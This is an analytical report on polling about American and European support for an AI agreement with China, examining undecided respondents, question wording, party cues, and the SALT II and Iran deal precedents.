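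In experiments published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Some who gave an opinion were probably guessing from the title, since a person who distrusts the government might well oppose anything called a "Public Affairs Act". A pollster could run the same test today by asking about an invented AI accord with China alongside a real proposal.

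Early polls on AI show signs of the same problem. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put the figure at 48%. Its question offered more degrees of good and harm, and 19% expected an even balance, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". The results would probably not have differed so much if people had settled views. Rethink Priorities warned that more work was needed to make sure such questions measured real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions".

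### How many Americans say they have no view

Americans have heard much more about AI since then. In early 2026, 78% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). But in the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey, 40% still said they did not know enough to weigh the risks of adopting AI against the benefits (El Baz and Bach 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*). The table compares that survey with an earlier Council poll (Smeltz and El Baz 2025, *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*).

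| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation:** not enough | 44% | 52% |
| Just enough | 11% | 16% |
| Too much | 7% | 15% |
| Don't know enough to say | 37% | 16% |
| **Benefits:** worth the risks | 29% | 21% |
| Not worth the risks | 27% | 39% |
| Don't know enough to say | 43% | 40% |

El Baz and Bach interpret the drop from 37% to 16% as a sign that the public knows more about AI. Part of the drop may come from wording, because the 2025 poll asked about "AI and quantum computing" together, and 79% of respondents were unfamiliar with quantum computing. But wording probably doesn't explain all of it, because the 2025 question on risks and benefits also mentioned quantum computing, and its "don't know" share has hardly changed. More people are now willing to say whether AI needs more regulation, but they may not know what the current regulations are.

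People who have recently formed a view on regulation seem to differ from those who already had one. Among respondents with an opinion, the share saying there was not enough regulation fell from 71% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Among all respondents, that share rose by eight points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 21 points. These are net changes between two samples, so they don't track individuals, but they give reason to doubt that undecided people will eventually split the way decided people have.

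Anyone who drops the undecided from a result makes that assumption. In July 2026, 39% of Americans said AI's benefits were not worth the risks. Without the 40% who didn't know, the figure becomes 39/60, or 65%. A headline could then read "two thirds of Americans say AI isn't worth the risks", when only 39% said so. That view would have a majority only if at least 28% of the undecided came to share it. This could easily happen, but the poll doesn't show that it would.

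Opponents of cooperation can do the same thing. In a YouGov poll, 53% of respondents said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies. Leaving out those who were unsure would raise that figure to 84%.

A pollster can also hide undecided respondents by not offering a "don't know" option. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a May survey in which 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed, and 27% chose "neither". The negative share is almost the same as the Council's, but the positive share is 14 points higher. Some people who would have told the Council that they didn't know may have agreed with Verasight's statement simply because it was presented to them. The samples and wording also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

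Americans are just as unsure about China. When YouGov asked about Xi Jinping, 16% had a favourable opinion, 44% had an unfavourable one, and 41% didn't know. Among people without a college degree, 48% didn't know, compared with 28% of those with one. Yet when Pew asked about confidence in Xi, 71% had little or none and only about 12% expressed no view. Confidence and favourability differ, but the gap suggests that some of Pew's 71% know little about Xi and were expressing a general wariness of China. Campaigners who dismiss support for an agreement as uninformed should be equally careful with figures on distrust.

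Some respondents also lack facts that matter for arms control. When YouGov asked respondents to tick every country that has nuclear weapons, 63% ticked China and 21% ticked Germany, which has none of its own. Only 73% ticked the United States, so inattention probably accounts for some of the errors. Still, a person who doesn't know that China has nuclear weapons will learn little from a comparison between an AI agreement and a missile treaty.

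### Who Americans think is ahead in AI

In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%). Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to put China ahead (36%), though users were less often unsure (28% to 38%).

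*More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) quotes President Trump saying "We're leading China" on the day Pew published its results. But only 17% of Republicans had told Pew that the United States was ahead.

The evidence on the most capable models favours Trump's view. By late 2026 the strongest models available to the public came from American companies, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were some months behind. But the 36% were not necessarily all mistaken, because Pew asked about "developing" AI, and respondents may have been thinking of robots, factories or surveillance, or of how quickly China was catching up.

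The three-to-one margin also depends on asking people to compare the two countries. In May, YouGov asked respondents to rate each country's AI research separately, and 48% rated China's as better than average or the best in the world, the same share as for American research. More people called American research the best (12%) than Chinese research (6%). Perhaps many Americans think both countries are strong, and choose China when they have to compare because they have heard so much about its progress.

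This belief could raise or lower support for an agreement, depending on the terms. A freeze would put off people who think China is leading. But if both countries accepted the same ceiling, the leading country would reach it first and give up more. Someone who thought China was ahead might support that agreement because she expected it to hold China back, then turn against it on learning that it would restrain American companies first.

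Democrats are more likely to believe that China leads in AI and are also keener on engagement, so the party figures give no sign that this belief makes people hostile to cooperation. But the parties differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether the belief affects support. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of respondents which country has the leading models before asking everyone about an agreement.

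### The University of Maryland survey

Pollsters can address low knowledge by giving people information before asking for their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did this in a survey of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. The survey's proposals included a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose when to fire without a human decision. The 74% support for such a treaty that CISSM reports comes from this survey, so the two should count as one result.

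The questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took about 20 minutes, and the treaty came last, after proposals on testing, auditing and deepfakes. Respondents read what the weapons are, why armed forces want them (thousands could operate at once without a human controller for each), and why people worry they might hit civilians. Under the treaty, AI could find and lock onto a target, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. A United Nations agency would enforce this rule. Member countries would have to disclose how their weapons use AI and let the agency inspect those weapons, and countries that stayed out would come under pressure to ban the weapons too.

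Respondents then rated four arguments, in this order:

| Side | Argument | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For | Fully autonomous weapons are too risky and could kill thousands of civilians | 81% |
| Against | AI may be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and countries that refuse to sign or cheat would gain an advantage | 60% |
| Against | Existing treaties already ban weapons that kill indiscriminately | 64% |
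| For | Existing law is not enough, and nobody can know how the weapons will behave until they are in battle | 74% |

At the end, 74% favoured American efforts to create the treaty and 26% opposed them. Support was 77% among Democrats, 75% among Republicans and 63% among independents.

Majorities found every argument convincing, so the gap between the two sides is more informative than a high rating for any one argument. Since 74% favoured the treaty and 60% found the argument about cheating convincing, at least 34% must have found that argument convincing and still wanted a treaty with inspections. That is encouraging for supporters of an AI agreement with China. However, the argument also covered accuracy and soldiers' safety, and some people may have been rating those parts.

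The 74% also includes some lukewarm support. Just before the final question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 66% rated it above 5, so at least 8% of respondents favoured a treaty they rated no better than tolerable. Almost nobody skipped the final question, and the results show no sizeable group without a view.

This measures considered opinion in the limited sense that it records what people recommend after reading a short case for each side. Their answers may be closer to how they would react during a real treaty debate. It can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind, because the programme did not ask for opinions beforehand or survey a comparison group that had not read it.

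Critics have reason to suspect that the design steers people towards approval. Supporters' arguments for the treaty came both first and last. Respondents had also spent most of the survey reading about harms from AI, which could have made them more cautious by the time they reached the questions about weapons. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side reviewed the material for accuracy and balance. Such review guards against false or weak arguments, but it doesn't remove the effects of order, and reviewers can't know which arguments would dominate an actual campaign.

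The treaty section never names China, which is the biggest omission for the present question. Respondents read that "countries or terrorist groups" might cheat, but opponents in a Senate debate would certainly name China. The briefing also didn't mention that the US government opposed such a ban. Knowing this might have lowered support among people who trust the administration.

The respondents came from opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9%. The programme's reported margin of error of ±3.0 points assumes random selection, which opt-in panels don't provide. People willing to read policy briefings for 20 minutes may also be unusually interested in politics or open to expert advice.

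In February 2024, an earlier survey by the Program for Public Consultation asked about a proposal closer to a limit on AI development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that voters favoured American efforts to set up an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. The six proposals in the 2025 results do not include this one, so they don't show whether people who want to control autonomous weapons would also accept international oversight of commercial models.

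### Deliberation and better-informed respondents

Deliberative polls give respondents more than a written briefing. James Fishkin, who developed them, contrasts them with conventional polls in *Strategies of Public Consultation* (Fishkin, 2006). The organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced material, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the original questions. The change in answers suggests how public opinion might shift if people had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

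*Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* (2021) argues for using the method on contested new technologies and reports that online versions can be affordable. In 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford worked with Meta to run a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants judged rules for a product, so the results provide little evidence about whether Americans would accept limits on AI alongside China.

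*Deliberative Distortions* reports only faint tendencies for views within groups to converge and to become more moderate, despite the common worry that group discussion distorts opinion by pushing everyone towards the same view, making groups more extreme, or letting confident people dominate. It also notes that such effects depend on how organisers design the event. In discussions of an AI agreement, the choice of experts would matter a lot. A panel of AI safety researchers and a panel of specialists on Chinese espionage could both be accurate and leave participants with quite different impressions.

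Without a deliberative poll on the subject, we can compare people with more and less education, though education is a poor substitute for knowledge of AI or China. In YouGov's May survey, graduates were less often unsure, and their views were more sharply divided by topic:

| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Seek a closer relationship with China | 32% | 41% |
| Share medical research: should | 36% | 46% |
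| Share medical research: should not | 31% | 30% |
| Share AI research: should | 10% | 11% |
| Share AI research: should not | 50% | 59% |

Graduates were more open to China in general and to sharing medical research, but more likely to oppose sharing AI research. With about 690 respondents without a degree and 380 with one, the margin of error on a difference between the two groups is roughly ±8 points after weighting, so these nine- and ten-point gaps only just exceed it. They still cast doubt on the hope that Americans will want to share AI research once they are better informed.

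In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, by contrast, support for a treaty rose with education, from 69% among people with a high-school education or less to 87% among those with postgraduate degrees. These findings are compatible, just as support for shared limits is compatible with opposition to chip sales, and people with more education may draw the distinction more clearly. But education is also correlated with income, age and party, and none of these comparisons shows that learning more about AI causes anyone to favour an agreement.

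### What an uninformed preference can endorse

Polls on AI and China still have some value despite these problems, because different questions about AI would not keep producing similar results if most people were answering at random. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, although the answer options changed the size of the gap considerably. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

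People also don't need technical knowledge to have a reasonable preference about outcomes. Someone who has never heard of a computing threshold can want her government to avoid a war, keep humans in control of weapons, or refuse to help a rival's armed forces. Voters judge budgets and trade deals without technical knowledge too, and few people suggest that their preferences don't count.

Low knowledge limits what anyone can claim on respondents' behalf. A poll might show that people want the two governments to prevent an AI disaster, but not that they endorse a particular cap on computing power or would let Chinese inspectors into a data centre in Virginia, unless the pollster explained those terms and described the objections realistically. Even then, their support could rest on a mistaken belief, such as that China is ahead and would have to give up more.

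## Check whether the answers last

Even an informed majority can disappear before a vote. Finding out whether support for an AI agreement with China would last means checking three things, each with different data. The national total is stable if about the same share of people give a particular answer each time, which researchers can check by asking new samples the same question in the same words. Individual opinions are stable if people repeat their answers when interviewed again, which only a panel study can show. Support is robust if it survives an organised campaign against a real agreement, and testing that requires polls from before and during the campaign.

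A steady total can hide a lot of movement. If 55% favour an agreement in two successive polls, 15% of the public may have dropped their support while another 15% took it up. When the share giving an answer goes from *a* to *b* percent, the share of people who moved into or out of that answer lies between these limits:

fewest movers = the difference between *a* and *b*

most movers = the smaller of *a* + *b* and 200 − *a* − *b*

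Pollsters have repeated questions about AI's risks and about engagement with China, but none of the polls discussed so far repeats a question about an AI agreement with China or follows the same people's views of one. A panel study would not be hard to arrange. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) already took its respondents' party from an earlier interview with the same people. There can be no data from a real campaign against an agreement until an agreement exists. Experiments that test arguments are a partial substitute, but their respondents read a paragraph once, while a campaign over a treaty lasts for months.

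### Repeated questions about AI

The Chicago Council's question on AI's risks and benefits comes closest to showing a proper trend. El Baz and Bach report that the share who thought the benefits were not worth the risks rose from 27% to 39% in a year. Even with only 1,000 people in each survey, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about four points. However, the question wasn't repeated exactly, because the 2025 version mentioned quantum computing.

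Opinion of AI has therefore probably worsened, but the share of adults who switched to or from the negative answer could be from 12% to 66%. The change is also weak evidence about views on cooperating with China, because someone who has become more worried about AI might want a deal with Beijing or might only want stricter rules at home.

National totals can also change quickly. In the Council's surveys, support for engagement with China rose 17 points in two years, and it could presumably fall as fast.

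Comparing polls with different wording can easily suggest a false trend. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In July, the Chicago Council found that 52% thought there was not enough regulation. The 13-point difference is not good evidence that support for regulation fell over those four months or so. Almost everyone in the Annenberg survey gave an opinion, and without its undecided respondents the Council's figure is 63%, close to Annenberg's. The Council's own question showed a rise over the previous year.

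### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from a political leader that supporters use to form their own view. Cues can influence opinion most when people don't yet associate an issue with either party, and AI still seems to be such an issue. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 24% of all respondents said the two would have done about the same. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 16% of voters had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% on six other issues.

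Trump's signals have been mixed enough that a loyal supporter could find a cue for almost any position. On 14 September 2026, four months after visiting Xi in Beijing, he called AI leaders' warnings a "HOAX" (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). Eleven days later, the White House announced its AI dialogue with China. In November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on a human role in military AI.

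Republican support for engaging with China rose from 33% to about 44% between two Chicago Council surveys, one taken before the Beijing visit and one after. Trump may have influenced this rise, but a lot else happened that year, including arguments over tariffs, and most of the national rise came before the visit. If Republicans were following Trump, his keenest supporters would probably have moved first, yet most MAGA Republicans still wanted to limit China's power in July 2026. A pollster could measure Trump's influence by telling a random half of respondents that he backs an agreement.

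Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe an experiment on a related idea, that voters accept peace overtures more readily from leaders known to be tough. The usual example is Richard Nixon, the anti-communist president who opened relations with China. In April and May 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens read about a fictional president in 2027, when relations with China were tense. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there to conciliate China, and the other half read that he had left policy unchanged.

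Conciliation raised disapproval of the president by 35 points if he was a dove and by 12 points if he was a hawk. This 23-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its margin of error is roughly ±11 points before weighting, with about 300 people in each of the four groups. Respondents next learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing. Respondents were also more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, reach the same conclusion from a series of experiments, though they call earlier evidence mixed.

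This suggests that Trump could win support for an AI agreement more easily than a president with a softer reputation, though even the hawkish president in the experiment lost support at first. The experiment also differs from Trump's case. The fictional president made a one-sided gesture, whereas an agreement would bind China too. The researchers measured approval of the president, and someone can disapprove of a president while supporting his treaty. Trump's friendlier meetings with Xi may also have weakened his reputation as a hawk.

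A president's popularity probably matters too. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed more than 500 polls, mostly on nuclear arms control. Nixon won over his strongest supporters, who had at first opposed SALT I, his 1972 arms agreements with the Soviet Union, but they were only about a tenth of the public. Graham concludes that presidents can lead opinion only when more than half the public approves of them, and then by at most 10 to 15 points. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 34% of voters approved of Trump's performance. By Graham's rule, Trump might reassure his own supporters about an agreement without changing many other people's minds.

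### The SALT II treaty in 1979

SALT II would have limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 2,250 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers each. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but the Senate never ratified it.

Opinion of the treaty depended heavily on the question. NBC News and the Associated Press asked people whether they favoured a new agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons, and Graham reports that about 70% did throughout the period. Interviewers also asked the same respondents about SALT II by name. They first asked whether people had heard or read enough about it to have an opinion, then asked only those who had whether they supported it. The table gives the results for all adults in 1979, with the last row calculated from the others.

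| | March | April–May | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard enough | 79% | 64% | 58% | 54% | 44% |
| Favoured SALT II | 13% | 26% | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Opposed it | 6% | 7% | 17% | 23% | 26% |
| Not sure | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Favoured it, among those who had heard enough | 62% | 72% | 50% | 43% | 45% |

Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, cites the fall from 72% to 43% as part of a "precipitous" decline in support. Those percentages leave out everyone who had not heard enough to form an opinion. Among all adults, support was almost the same in October as in the spring, while opposition rose by 19 points. On balance, almost everyone who formed an opinion during the debate opposed the treaty.

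Gallup's results show the same pattern. Among people who had heard of SALT II, support for ratification fell from 51% in March to 34% in October. But many more people had heard of the treaty by October, so support among all adults barely changed (about 30% to 28%), while opposition rose from about 11% to 28%. These are net changes, and some supporters may well have switched sides while new ones replaced them.

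The questions stayed practically the same, so the rise in opposition was real. The gap between 70% support for an agreement and 26% for SALT II existed before most of that rise, and the screening question caused part of the gap. A March 1979 poll by the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the treaty, shows how much the answer options mattered. It offered five positions, and only 20% of respondents chose one of the two supportive ones. Another 42% chose the option that they would like more protection for the United States before supporting the treaty. Two months later, the pollster Louis Harris found 76% in favour of "a new SALT arms agreement".

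In the same Harris survey, 72% agreed that the Russians would probably find a way to cheat, so at least 48% must have expected cheating and still favoured an agreement. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that distrusting the other government doesn't automatically turn people against a deal.

Researchers disagree about how much the opponents' campaign achieved. Platt thinks groups like the Committee influenced both elite and popular opinion, and also blames Carter's administration for presenting the treaty as a marginal improvement. Graham argues that the public was becoming more hawkish before these groups organised, and that they changed opinion of the treaty by 10 points at most. He thinks they succeeded mainly by connecting SALT II to people's existing worries about Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, 71% of Americans favoured asking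 the Senate to delay ratification.

### The Iran nuclear deal in 2015

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and other countries to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. In a poll that March by ABC News and the Washington Post, 59% of Americans favoured such a deal and 31% opposed it, even though many doubted that it would stop Iran from building nuclear weapons (Langer, 2015, *Americans Favor Deal With Iran by 2-1*).

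After negotiators reached the Iran deal, some polls found majorities for it and others found majorities against it. Los Angeles Times' *Do Americans support the Iran deal?* (2015) attributes much of this difference to wording. The Post and ABC told respondents that the deal would lift sanctions in exchange for Iran agreeing not to produce nuclear weapons, and that sanctions could follow if Iran didn't comply. Pew asked how much people had heard about the agreement, then whether they approved "from what you know", without describing any terms. The September results in the table come from Jewish Journal (2015) and Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015).

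| Poll | July: for / against | September: for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post/ABC, terms described | 56% / 37% | 51% / 41% |
| Pew, terms not described, all adults | 33% / 45% | 21% / 49% |
| Pew, only people who had heard of the deal | 38% / 48% | 27% / 57% |

In September, polls by Pew and by the Post and ABC, taken within days of each other, differed by 30 points on support for the same deal. Over the summer, support had fallen by 12 points in Pew's polls and by five in the Post/ABC polls. Anyone who compared the Post/ABC figure from July with Pew's from September would have reported a 35-point fall, about three times what Pew measured.

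The 12-point fall in support that Pew found is too large to be sampling error, but few of the lost supporters seem to have become opponents. Disapproval rose by only four points, while the share with no opinion rose from 22% to 30%. Opposition to SALT II grew as more people formed opinions, whereas in 2015 public attention fell as Congress prepared to vote. The share who had heard at least a little about the deal dropped from 79% to 69%.

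Among Democrats who had heard a lot about the deal, approval held steady, at 74% in July and 76% in September, Pew Research Center found. Among people of any party who had heard only a little, it fell from 34% to 20%. In a survey that began the day the deal was announced, 59% of Democrats who knew of it approved and 75% of Republicans disapproved (Pew Research Center, 2015). The bipartisan support for AI rules in today's polls could split just as quickly if the parties took opposite sides on a specific agreement.

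iMediaEthics' *Three of four Americans don't know what Iran nuclear deal is* reports that 55% said they didn't know the purpose of the Iran nuclear deal, and another 11% thought it let Iran build a limited number of nuclear weapons. The Post and ABC's description may have given many respondents the only facts they had about the deal. Their figure is a fair estimate of how people react to a short, favourable summary, while Pew's is a fair estimate of what people thought without one. An AI agreement would also need polls both with and without a summary.

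### How far the comparison goes

These two cases can't be used to predict what would happen to an AI agreement with China. Both were contested, so choosing them exaggerates how often support erodes. SALT I was popular in 1972, and the Senate approved its treaty by 88 votes to 2. SALT II reached the Senate when the president was unpopular and Americans increasingly wanted higher military spending.

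AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could help either supporters or opponents of an agreement. Most Americans now use AI and many worry about their jobs, so they may follow an AI agreement more closely than they followed missile limits. But the limits would apply to private companies with products to sell and money to campaign against them, and inspectors would find it harder to count AI systems than missile silos. The agreement's legal form also matters, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Barack Obama never submitted the Iran deal as a treaty, and it took effect despite weak public support because its opponents could not get a resolution against it through the Senate. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

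Still, both cases are good reasons to discount support for an agreement whose terms haven't been published. People who support "an AI agreement" can imagine whatever terms they like. Once negotiators publish the text, opponents can attack specific limits, and people who had no opinion may hear about those limits first.

### How much voters care

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 55% of voters supported shared AI safety standards with other countries. Graham suggests, based on four episodes of arms control, that opponents can successfully counter-attack policies with 50% to 59% support, while support above 70% usually deters them. The rule's reliability depends on the poll question, since arms control in general had 70% support throughout the fight over SALT II.

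How strongly each side feels also matters. Suppose 55% favour an agreement and 26% oppose it, but only one supporter in twenty would change their vote over it, compared with one opponent in five. Then 2.8% of voters would reward a senator for supporting the agreement and 5.2% would punish her. These proportions are invented, but a senator who expected something like them could reasonably vote against the majority.

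Few Americans base their vote on foreign policy. In July 2026, 37% said inflation and the cost of living mattered most to their vote in the midterm elections, and only 2% said the war with Iran did, according to Smeltz and colleagues. If a war the United States was fighting ranked that low, an agreement on AI would probably rank no higher.

Asking about a single issue can make it look much more important. In September 2026, 71% of voters told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Polls on SALT II are a reason to read that figure cautiously. In June 1979, 48% told CBS News and the New York Times that they would be more likely to vote for a presidential candidate who supported the treaty. But a month earlier, only 2% chose a SALT agreement when Harris asked them to pick the most important thing for Congress to do from a list of issues.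 The Committee on the Present Danger also polled people on how they would react if one of their senators voted against the treaty. 61% said it wouldn't make much difference, 18% would be more inclined to oppose the senator, and 14% would be more inclined to support him, so a vote against the treaty carried little electoral risk.

An agreement could matter more to voters if they connected it to their own lives. Few people named the Iran war as their main voting issue, but 86% thought it had been bad for the cost of living, and Smeltz and colleagues argue that this link makes foreign policy matter more to voters. Supporters of an AI agreement might argue that it would reduce job losses from AI. Opponents could answer that limits on AI would eliminate jobs too, and that some of those jobs would go to China if it cheated.

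## Repeat the checks for Europe

Europeans differ more by country in their views of China than Americans do by party. In spring 2026, 55% of Greeks and 27% of Swedes viewed China favourably, a gap of 28 points, compared with 16 points between Democrats and Republicans. Anyone who says that Europeans would back an AI agreement with China therefore needs to name the countries. A European average also depends on which countries the pollster included, and pollsters rarely include the same ones.

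### Views of China and the United States

*Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) has the best country-by-country figures. Pew interviewed 45,658 people in 37 countries, ten of them European, between February and May 2026. A companion report, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026), compares views of China and the US. The table shows the share of people with a favourable view of each, with 2023 figures where the companion report gives them.

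| | China, 2023 | China, 2026 | US, 2023 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 40% | 55% | 56% | 37% |
| Spain | 28% | 54% | 55% | 30% |
| Hungary | – | 53% | – | 58% |
| Italy | 36% | 51% | 60% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 27% | 46% | 59% | 41% |
| Poland | – | 39% | – | 49% |
| France | 22% | 36% | 52% | 27% |
| Netherlands | 20% | 34% | 58% | 25% |
| Germany | 19% | 33% | 57% | 27% |
| Sweden | 12% | 27% | 55% | 19% |

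In 2023 the United States was far more popular than China in all eight countries with figures for both years. By 2026 China was ahead in all eight, though only by five points in Britain. Poland is the one European country in the survey where the United States still has a clear lead.

Europeans have warmed to China less than headlines about this reversal can suggest. In Germany, a 38-point American lead became a six-point Chinese lead, a swing of 44 points. Germans' falling opinion of the United States accounts for 30 of those points, and their rising opinion of China for 14. China now leads the United States there even though 64% of Germans view China unfavourably. Falling opinion of the United States also accounts for about two thirds of the swing in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, but only about half of it in Britain and Spain.

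The two changes may be connected. iNFOnews' *Global views of China and Xi improve* reports that, in Pew's 2025 survey of 24 countries, eight preferred the United States, seven preferred China and the rest rated them about equally. Laura Silver of Pew suggested then that opinion of one power may shift when the other changes. If so, China could lose some of its gains under a more popular American president. Most Europeans expect relations with Washington to improve after Trump, according to Kobzová and Zerka (2026) in *Home alone*, a report for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank.

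Younger Europeans usually view China more favourably than older ones. In France, 51% of adults under 35 view it favourably, compared with 23% of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026). The figures are 65% and 46% in Spain and 54% and 37% in Britain. Hungary is the exception, at 44% and 58%. In Germany, people on the right are more favourable than people on the left (39% compared with 30%), whereas in America conservatives like China least.

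As in the United States, some people like China without trusting its government. In Spain, 54% view China favourably, but only 33% have confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, and 75% say his government does not respect its people's personal freedoms. So at least 29% of Spaniards (54 + 75 − 100) view China favourably and also say its government does not respect those freedoms. Xi's highest European confidence rating is 37%, in Greece and Britain. In Poland only 17% have confidence in him, but 24% expressed no view, so not all of the remaining 83% distrust him.

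### Partner, rival or adversary

In its polls, ECFR asks respondents how they see other countries in relation to their own. The 2023 options were: an ally with shared values and interests, a necessary partner "with which we must strategically cooperate", a rival, an adversary, or "don't know" (Responsible Statecraft, 2023). "Necessary partner" suits people who distrust China but think their country has to deal with it, which is roughly the attitude an AI agreement with Beijing would require.

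Many Europeans now choose that option. ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again* describes a November 2025 poll of 25,949 people in 21 countries. According to IBTimes UK, 45% of Europeans called China a necessary partner. Decode39's *Europe after Trump* reports that Ukraine and South Korea were the only places where a majority called China a rival or an adversary. Europeans now describe the United States similarly. In ECFR's 15-country poll in May 2026, half of the respondents called it a necessary partner and 11% called it an ally, down from 22% in November 2024.

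When pollsters ask about technology, though, Europeans see China as much more threatening. The Star's *Most Europeans want to keep same distance between US and China* (2025) describes a nine-country poll in which 44% called China Europe's main technological adversary, 9% said the United States, and 37% said both equally. So 81% put China first or joint first, against 46% for the United States. DW (2025) describes what appears to be the same poll, of 9,553 people in late November 2025.

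A few months later, a Politico poll suggested almost the reverse. It covered 6,698 people in six countries, and 36% of them saw the United States as a threat, according to Liu (2026), in *Europeans see US as threat, not ally*. The share was 51% in Spain, 37% in France and 13% in Poland, according to bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports*. Opinion of Washington was falling at the time, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Someone can fear Trump's threats over Greenland more than anything Beijing is doing and still think China is the bigger technological danger. The question about technology is more relevant to an AI agreement.

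The results differ when a question makes people take sides. A survey by IE University in Spain found that 29% of Europeans wanted Europe to side with China over the United States, up from 14% in 2023, according to CGTN's *More Europeans favor stronger China ties in tech* (2025). CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and may have selected findings that favor China, although it also reports that 72% of Germans still preferred the United States. In Spain, 52.8% chose China. The survey had just over 3,000 respondents in ten countries. If they were evenly divided, each country had roughly 300 respondents and a margin of error of about ±5.7 points, so the true Spanish figure could easily be a little under half.

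### Whom Europeans trust to regulate AI

In early 2025, Pew asked people in ten European countries how far they trusted China, the United States, the EU and their own country to regulate AI "effectively". Respondents could say a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure. The first four columns of figures in the table combine "a lot" and "some", and are from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

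| | Own country | EU | US | China | Distrust China | Not sure about China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% | 46% | 10% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 60% | 5% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | 34% | 31% | 55% | 13% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% | 62% | 15% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% | 65% | 12% |
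| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% | 74% | 8% |
| Sweden | 55% | 54% | 25% | 15% | 65% | 19% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% | 75% | 12% |

More people distrust China than trust it in every country, though the two groups are almost equal in Hungary. But most Europeans don't trust the United States on AI either. Trust in the two powers differs by only four points in France and is nearly equal in Italy. Greeks trust China more than they trust Greece, which probably reflects their opinion of their own government more than their opinion of China.

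The age gap can be large. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trust China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). In several countries, older people were more often unsure, which explains part of the gap there.

People in the "distrust China" column may still support an agreement. Someone who thinks China regulates AI badly has a good reason to want outside limits on it, with inspectors to check them, while someone who thinks China regulates AI well may see little need for an agreement. The 65% of Germans who distrust China could therefore include both the strongest supporters of binding limits and people who think Beijing would ignore them. Similarly, many Americans in 1979 expected the Soviet Union to cheat and still favoured an arms agreement with it.

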